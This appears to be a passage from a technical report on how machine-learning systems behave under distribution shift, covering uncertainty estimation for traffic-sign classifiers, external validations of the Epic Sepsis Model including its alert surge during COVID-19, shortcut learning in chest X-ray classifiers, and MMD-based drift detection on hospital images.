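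The GPS check works because engineers know where Germany ends and can measure how accurate the receiver is. For changes without a known boundary, such as a new style of sign, Fraunhofer IESE compares recent images with the training data using SafeML, a method it describes in *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024). SafeML measures a feature of the images, such as brightness, and calculates the distance between its distributions in training and in use. One such distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 50% of the training images but 90% of the recent ones fall below a certain brightness, the distance is at least 0.4.

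Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* converts the distance between a batch of images and the training data into an uncertainty between 0 and 1. The researchers corrupted traffic sign images with effects such as blur and fog and divided them into 1,500 batches of 50. They measured each batch's distance and the model's error rate on it, then fitted a curve that predicts the error rate from the distance. Ten batches of German signs received uncertainties from 0.00 to 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers received 0.88 to 1.00. For a person detector trained on everyday photographs, batches of similar photographs received 0.01 to 0.15 and batches of street scenes received 0.43 to 0.47.

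House numbers are an easy test, because a car is much more likely to encounter French signs than a stream of house numbers. The method also clearly separated the street scenes, which are a more realistic test. But the curve predicts an error rate, not the probability of being out of scope. A batch of foggy images would receive a high value even if fog is within the scope and the decision tree already accounts for it, so using the value as s in the wrapper's formula could count the fog twice. Batches are also a problem in a moving car, because fifty consecutive images may show only two signs, and their distribution will differ from that of the training data even on an ordinary German road.

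Kläs and colleagues had a more basic objection to quantifying how well such methods perform. Engineers have plenty of in-scope data for measuring how often a detector raises a false alarm, but they can't measure how often it catches out-of-scope inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues recommend these detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to rely on them in a numerical safety argument. Their objection seems right, because a detector that catches every house number may miss most redesigned German signs, and its score on house numbers wouldn't show that.

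### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Chugh and Dorn used to resize their highway forecasts, also works for traffic signs. It returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of a single class with an error probability. The engineer runs the model on, say, 999 labelled images and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. The 900th-smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every class for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most the threshold.

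If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3. If the model assigned an image a probability of 0.6 for a 30 km/h limit and 0.35 for an 80 km/h limit, the set would contain both. The car could then obey the lower limit until it has a better view.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% probability of falling among the lowest 900. With n labelled cases and a permitted error rate of α, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* explains. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets. The data can have any distribution, and Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal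 prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, considers conformal prediction the only framework that deserves the name "distribution-free".

*Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction via the MAPIE library* states, however, that conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable. If a car drives from summer into winter, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. The wrapper's bound for each leaf needs a similar assumption, that its test cases are independent and represent the intended conditions. The wrapper then adds the probability that the model is being used outside those conditions, which basic conformal prediction does not do. This makes the wrapper's guarantee more complete, but also dependent on someone's estimate of that probability.

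Conformal coverage is an average across situations, as it was for the highway forecasts. Overall coverage of 90% could mean 92% in clear weather and 52% in rain, if 5% of the images show rain. The wrapper has separate leaves for rain if the engineers listed it as a factor. Conformal prediction can also use a separate threshold for each group, but it then needs enough data in each group, as the wrapper does in each leaf. Dewolf studies a compromise that pools similar groups.

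The wrapper's bound rises when a leaf has few cases. The conformal guarantee still holds on average with a small sample, but a particular calibration set may give lower coverage. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, about 15% of calibration sets would give coverage below 87%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this problem.

Which method is more useful depends on what the system does next. A set of possible speed limits is useful to a car that can choose the safest one. For a yes-or-no question, the only set that expresses uncertainty is "yes or no", which is the same whether the error probability is 15% or 45%. Jöckel and colleagues chose the wrapper for blood cells because each network answered a yes-or-no question.

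### Unlisted factors and faulty sensors

The wrapper can separate only the situations that its quality factors describe. Suppose the quality factors don't include branches that partly cover a sign. In the test data, branches cover 1% of the signs in a leaf, and the model misreads 40% of those and 0.1% of the others. The leaf's error rate is then 0.5%, which is correct as an average. On a road lined with trees, where branches cover 20% of the signs, the error rate rises to 8.1%, but the wrapper still uses the same leaf's bound. More test data would make the 0.5% more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

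Checking for distribution shift may catch the change if branches alter the measured features enough. Engineers can also look for groups of errors within a leaf and check what the images have in common. Both methods work only if the missing factor leaves some trace in the data.

An unreliable sensor does less harm if it was equally unreliable during calibration. The earlier camera model erred on 2% of images in clear weather and 12% in rain. If 30% of the images are rainy and the sensor randomly misses a fifth of those, the model's true error rate is 2.8% when the sensor reports no rain. Engineers who calibrate with the sensor's readings will find about 2.8%, because the undetected rain falls in the same leaf as the clear weather. That estimate is correct, though less specific than it could be. If they calibrate with perfect weather records instead, they will find 2%, which is too low for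 a car that relies on the sensor.

The pedestrian study by Gerber and colleagues used the simulator's own weather settings, so its results do not include sensor errors. A sensor that breaks after calibration is worse, because if it always reports dry weather, the wrapper keeps using the clear-weather leaf while the error rate rises to 5%.

Rare conditions are a further problem because a realistic sample contains few examples of them. Kläs suggests generating artificial images, and the traffic sign study did so for every quality factor. Groß and colleagues believe that their results carry over to real images because the alterations were so realistic. That may be true of the general finding that several images are better than one, but it is less convincing for a bound of 0.72%. A small difference between real and artificial rain could push the error rate above that bound, and the confidence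 level accounts only for chance variation in the sample.

### Use outside the laboratory

The best public evidence of industrial interest is a project with IAV, an automotive engineering company. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*, the institute applied the wrapper to one of IAV's existing AI components and trained IAV staff in workshops. The publication reports neither error rates nor a finished product, so the project shows that the method can be applied to an industrial component, but not that its bounds hold in traffic.

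Work on SafeML, the statistical-distance method, continued in 2025. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists applications that include driving, robotics and drone inspection of offshore wind turbines. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, also cites the method. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposed a way to set the distance threshold for raising an alarm and the number of images to compare, but *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum computing, still describes threshold tuning as a challenge.

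## The Epic Sepsis Model across hospitals and during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves survival, but common early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many patients who never develop sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis. Its developer, Epic Systems, sells electronic health records and had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. Hundreds of hospitals have run the model on very different patients, and several have published how accurate it was.

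### How the model turns a record into an alert

The first version, which Epic released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies values from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, so the model is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

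The model calculates a new score every 15 or 20 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. The first version used the same weights everywhere, so a hospital could adapt it to its own patients mainly by changing the threshold.

### The validation at Michigan

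Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

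The AUC describes how well the model ranks patients, but the hospital also needs to know what happens at its threshold. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of other patients who don't. Patient Safety Solutions gives the study's figures as 33% and 83%. Applied to Michigan's stays, they imply roughly these numbers:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
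|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 840 | 1,710 | 2,550 |
| No sepsis | 6,100 | 29,800 | 35,900 |
| Total | 6,940 | 31,510 | 38,450 |

The model would therefore raise an alert in 18% of all stays and still miss two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts would be correct (the positive predictive value), so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the study's researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are a poor guide to when it began. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, from a later period that partly overlapped with the first study's. The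 AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A score that rises only after sepsis has begun can improve the first figure but gives no early warning.

Accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

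Label shift would cause some of this variation even if the model worked equally well everywhere. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, at a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, 4% of alerts would be correct instead of 12%. Label shift alone would not change the sensitivity, but the county departments' sensitivity was less than half of Michigan's.

### Fewer patients and more alerts in spring 2020

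In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) then counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 and including at most one alert per patient per day.

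| Weeks after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier patients away. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert and nothing else had changed, the earlier 953 daily alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, or 14%. The cancellations can therefore explain at most about 5 points of the 11-percentage-point rise in the share of patients with alerts.

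The weekly figures support the same conclusion. In the first week after the first case, the number of patients fell by 13% and alerts hardly changed, as expected if healthier patients were leaving. Between the second and third weeks, the number of patients fell by only 3% but alerts rose by 31%. By then, the hospitals must have been treating sicker patients, or at least patients whose records produced higher scores.

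### What kind of shift the pandemic caused

The cancelled operations look like covariate shift, because they changed the mix of patients but not the correct label for a given record. If COVID-19 also changed the share of patients with sepsis, there was label shift. There may have been concept shift too, because fever and fast breathing became more likely to come from a virus. Whether this changed the correct label depends on how sepsis is defined, since a viral infection that damages the organs can also count as sepsis.

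The study did not measure accuracy, so the alert counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The 410 extra alerts a day could all have been false or all have been correct warnings about very ill people. Wong and colleagues cite Finlayson and colleagues' *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for the view that dataset shift could explain the rise, but add that accurate alerts are also disruptive when staff are short.

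Kamran and colleagues also cite a finding that the model's AUC was similar for patients with and without COVID-19 despite a large difference in alerts. This is possible because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If one patient's score rises from 3 to 6 and another's from 5 to 8, their ranking stays the same, but both now trigger an alert. A hospital that monitored only the AUC could have missed the change that the nurses noticed.

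Michigan had reason to pause the alerts even without identifying the shift, because a correct alert could still prompt the wrong response. Many hospitals' procedures for responding to a sepsis alert assume a bacterial infection, and antibiotics don't treat a virus. The hospital also gave up little by pausing the alerts if they were still missing two thirds of cases, as they had in 2019.

### Doctors' orders as a sign of what they suspect

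A patient's record also describes what the staff have done. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, or a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen. The doctor's suspicion is part of the situation, and the orders add evidence of it to the model's input data. The first version of the model even used antibiotics as an input.

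Such information can give a model a high AUC without helping the doctor. If doctors order blood cultures for 72% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, a model that only checks whether anyone has ordered one would have an AUC of 0.81. Before doctors order any cultures, the model would give every patient the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5.

Kamran and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model after discarding every score recorded after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, the first of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

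| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model was no better than chance.

Epic's model may have performed worse earlier in a stay partly because the record contains less data then, so the drop does not prove that the model merely copied the doctors. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the time of the first relevant order and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, none of which depend on new orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the lack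 of early data may explain more than half of the loss.

This evaluation may also be too strict, because people order lactate tests for many reasons, and a warning that arrives after the test but before the antibiotics could still speed up treatment. When Kamran and colleagues discarded only the scores from after the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is above chance but still far too low to be of much help.

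Because the model depends on clinicians' orders, its scores can also change when ordering habits change. If a hospital starts taking blood cultures from everyone with a fever, a score that relies on such orders will rise even though the patients are no sicker. US quality rules encourage hospitals to treat possible sepsis early, so ordering habits can change for reasons unrelated to the patients.

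The opposite error is also possible. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how a model may give a patient a low score only because nobody has ordered any tests. The low score may then reassure the doctor and delay the tests further.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

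That study covered 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To make the results comparable, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
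| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. This is good evidence that the second version is better, although it had the advantage of local tuning.

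A hospital can't copy its alarm threshold from another hospital. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer.

The last row of the table matters because the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count result, since the model is unreliable that early without one. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which were 70% of the total, so those it caught made up only 42% of all cases. An alarm could hardly have given the excluded patients much warning, but the 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases that a hospital can expect the model to catch.

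### Does the new version warn doctors earlier?

When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This is much higher than 0.47, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2026 study used Sepsis-3, a research definition which counts an infection only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics, so it excludes cases that nobody treated. The alerts were also live, so a doctor who responded to one by ordering a culture and antibiotics could make it count as correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not rise after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests this effect was small.

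Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. Across the same 198,494 encounters, the model's AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition used in US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 for one that public health authorities use.

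Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before treatment began. For Sepsis-3, their method largely guarantees this result for two of the three orders they examined. They dated the start of sepsis from the first culture or antibiotics, so discarding scores from after those orders removes almost nothing. The lactate test was not part of that definition, and discarding scores from after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still well above chance, but the fall is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. The second version of the model also still uses medication and procedures as inputs.

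Even a warning before the official start of sepsis may come too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. The median warning time at Mass General Brigham was 3.4 hours at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms. Sepsis is probably easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward, so doctors may act later in practice than they recommended in the survey.

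### Why the same model can score 0.86 and 0.62

The AUC also depends on which patients the researchers include. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of these patients were clearly at low risk, so they were easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The 2021 Michigan study, which reported an AUC of 0.63, covered only hospital stays, so part of the apparent progress since then comes from easier comparisons.

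Evaluators must also choose whether to count patients or predictions. Most studies use each patient's highest score, but staff see a stream of scores and must decide how to respond to each alert. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version both ways at three hospitals near Boston, without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 per patient. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

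The other two studies of the second version found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for individual predictions over 4 to 12 hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, but how the AUC was calculated probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay, so they compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. The other studies appear to have pooled all hours. Most sepsis at the Boston hospitals began within 12 hours of arrival, so a pooled AUC also increases when a model gives higher scores to new arrivals, which doesn't help staff decide which new arrival to examine.

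Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient after the first one, to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced later alerts that would have come closer to when sepsis began. Their paper is a preprint from a single health system, but the result is a good reason to test the alarm with its muting rule switched on.

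### What a hospital has to measure for itself

Before switching the alerts on, a hospital should run the tuned model silently on its current patients. It needs a few hundred sepsis cases for a useful answer. With 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 400 cases about 5. If 3% of patients have sepsis, 400 cases require about 13,000 patients. The hospital should then measure:

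- Sensitivity and the number of alerts per day at several thresholds, with the planned muting rule, so that it can choose a workload its staff can manage.
- The same figures for scores from before the first relevant order, and how long before that order the alert would have come.
- Accuracy in each department. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.
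- The share of sepsis cases in which the model gives no usable score in time.
- The accuracy of a simple alternative. Kamran and colleagues' model without orders was almost as good as Epic's first version before patients met the sepsis criteria, with an AUC of 0.60 against 0.62.

All of these depend on a definition of sepsis, so the hospital should choose one in advance and have doctors check it against a sample of records.

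After the system goes live, the quickest warning of a change is the share of patients who trigger an alert, which is available the same day and requires no diagnoses. In the 24 hospitals, this share had risen from 9% to 15% two weeks after the first COVID-19 case. The hospital should also track how often doctors order cultures and lactate tests, since a change in these habits can affect both the scores and the recorded number of sepsis cases. Somebody must have the authority to pause the alerts, as Michigan did.

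Accuracy can fall while the number of alerts stays stable, so the hospital has to keep comparing alerts with diagnoses. Dutta and colleagues did this every week for almost six months and found no decline. They had about 240 sepsis cases a week. MetroHealth, a single hospital in Cleveland, had about 34, so it would need seven weeks of data for an equally precise estimate and would notice a sudden change much later.

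Live alerts also make accuracy harder to measure. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, it counts as a false alarm. The clearest way to test whether the alerts help is to switch them on for randomly chosen patients and compare their treatment and survival with everyone else's. Weaker comparisons have given mixed results for the first version. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no faster antibiotic treatment, while Dutta and colleagues cite one that found the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alerts began. The second study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff who were more alert to sepsis also recorded milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alerts saved no lives.

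## Chest X-ray classifiers across hospitals and during COVID-19

An X-ray image, like a patient's record, contains traces of how the hospital works. The scanner, the patient's position, the left or right marker and the compression software all affect the pixels. A classifier that learns to use these traces can do well in tests and then worse at another hospital.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

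In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the models on new patients from both places and on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The program that labelled these images from radiologists' reports counted a case as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the same image could have received different labels at different hospitals.

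The table gives each network's AUC, which here measures how well it ranks images with pneumonia above images without it.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on images from a single hospital did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

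The network trained on both collections has the most revealing results. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within each hospital, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital alone. The pooled figure is higher because it includes comparisons between hospitals. Going by the overall shares, about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A program that simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get all such pairs right. For pairs from the same hospital it could only guess, so its AUC would be

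0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues tested a program that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate and ignored the image. It scored 0.861, better than either single-hospital network did on its own hospital's patients.

### How a hospital cue raises the test score

To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do that, and it identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images and 96% of Indiana images. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left or right, and its style was a strong clue to the hospital. Cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

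The cue affects accuracy in four steps:

1. Pneumonia is much more common at one training hospital than at the other.
2. Training rewards whatever helps to predict the label, so the network learns to raise the score of any image with that hospital's traces.
3. The test images come from the same hospitals. The cue still predicts pneumonia there, so the AUC rises even if the network has learned nothing more about lungs.
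4. At a third hospital, the traces are absent or have a different cause, such as a scanner of the same make. If they are absent from all images, the cue no longer helps. If some images have them, those images get higher scores whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

Suppose that signs in the lungs give a sick patient a score of 2 and a healthy patient a score of 1. If the healthy patient's scanner adds 3 points, that patient scores 4, and the network wrongly ranks them as more likely to be sick. The network detects the scanner very accurately, but the association it learned between scanner and disease no longer holds.

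Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, but the rate among each hospital's patients varied from group to group.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
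| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the most extreme group, the odds of pneumonia were about 110 times as high at one hospital as at the other, so recognising the hospital was very useful for predicting pneumonia. As the difference in rates grew, the network did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise, because the margins of error there are about 0.09 either way, but the network did worse there with all four unequal groups than with the balanced one.

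Hospitals may still benefit from pooling their data. Of the three networks trained on the full collections, the one trained on both had the highest AUC in Indiana, perhaps because it had learned from more varied images. However, the AUC of 0.931 overestimates how well it performed there.

The problem can also occur when a classifier is trained and used at a single hospital. A network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test cases. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia appeared in 41% of the ward images and 33% of the emergency images. The use of a portable scanner, like an order for a blood culture, also reflects what staff already think about the patient. A classifier could use that cue to make accurate predictions at many hospitals without helping doctors.

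### COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, several research groups trained classifiers on COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. In one pair of images, replacing the left–right marker on the negative image with the one from the positive image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Using positive and negative images from the same region of Spain did not solve the problem.

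DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, for example. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a classifier could use sex as a cue and still score well at both.

### Comparing recent images with earlier ones

A hospital can't easily tell whether a deployed classifier's accuracy has changed, because someone must first establish the correct answer for each image. The hospital can check much sooner whether the images themselves have changed, by using a two-sample test to assess whether recent images and a set of reference images could have come from the same distribution.

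Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, divide the check into three stages:

1. Compress each image into a short list of numbers, since most tests work poorly on thousands of pixels.
2. Calculate how much the two sets of lists differ.
3. Raise an alarm if a difference that large would be rare without any shift. The usual limit is 5%.

One way to compress an X-ray is to use the classifier's own outputs, such as its probabilities for 14 findings. This method, called black box shift detection, needs no extra model or correct labels. It was originally justified for label shift. In the earlier flu example, a change in the share of patients with flu changed the share that the model flagged. If the model had flagged 50% of patients whether or not they had flu, the flagged share would have stayed at 50% regardless of the number of flu cases.

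### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common way to measure the difference between the two samples. It starts with a measure of similarity between two compressed images a and b,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ σ),

which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly the similarity falls, and Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between images. The squared discrepancy is then

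MMD² = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the recent sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

The averages within each sample exclude comparisons of an image with itself. If both samples come from the same distribution, images are on average as similar across samples as within them, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose compression reduces each image to one number. The two reference images have the values 0 and 1, the two recent ones have the values 2 and 3, and σ is 1. The similarity between the two images in each sample is 0.37, and the average similarity between images from different samples is 0.10, so MMD² is about 0.53.

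A permutation test checks whether 0.53 is large by dividing the same images into two groups in other ways and recalculating the result each time. Four images can form two pairs in only three ways. The other two ways give −0.02 and −0.52, so the real division has the largest value. But it would have the largest value one time in three by chance, so the p-value is 1/3, far above the 5% limit. With so few images, the p-value can't be lower however different they are, so the test can't justify an alarm. With four images in each sample, there are 35 possible divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or 2.9%.

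### How often the tests detect a change

Rabanser and colleagues tried the methods on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They altered the test sets by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing some images of one class, among other changes. The table gives the share of these shifts that each of four of the methods detected.

| Compression | Test | 10 recent images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
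|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each pixel separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's probabilities | Each probability separately | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained neural network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Network trained to tell old images from new | Its accuracy against guessing | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The separate tests use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, as SafeML can for traffic signs. With ten probabilities, each test uses a stricter threshold of 0.5%, because ten tests at 5% would raise too many false alarms. Even so, the classifier's probabilities detected shifts best overall, including shifts other than label shift.

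Small changes were hard to detect. Checking the classifier's probabilities detected weak added noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. Small changes may also do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes in the standard training set of digits lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, a shift that nobody had introduced. The difference was statistically clear but did not make the classifier less accurate.

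### Chest X-rays in Ontario as COVID-19 arrived

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas on 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults. The X-rays were taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system with three sites in Mississauga, Ontario.

The classifier estimated the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia and lung opacity. Kore and colleagues used 10,000 images from early 2016 to adapt an existing network to the hospital. They measured its accuracy against findings that a program extracted from radiologists' reports.

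They compared three detectors, all using MMD with a permutation test:

- An image detector used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers.
- An output detector used the classifier's 14 probabilities.
- A combined detector used both.

For the pandemic, they drew 500 recent images from a 30-day period and 500 reference images from an earlier 30-day period, leaving 30 days between the two. They moved both periods forward through time and extended any period with too few images until it had 500.

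COVID-19 changed the images because hazy patches in both lungs became much more common and fewer people came to hospital for other reasons. The combined detector found the change when the first wave arrived and again when it ended, though with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, stayed about the same.

The design probably explains some of the delay. If half the images in the most recent 30 days must come from the pandemic before the difference is large enough, there can't be an alarm until about day 15. The reference period also moved, so an alarm meant that the images differed from those of about two months earlier, not from the training images of 2016. A slow change, such as an ageing population, might therefore never trigger one.

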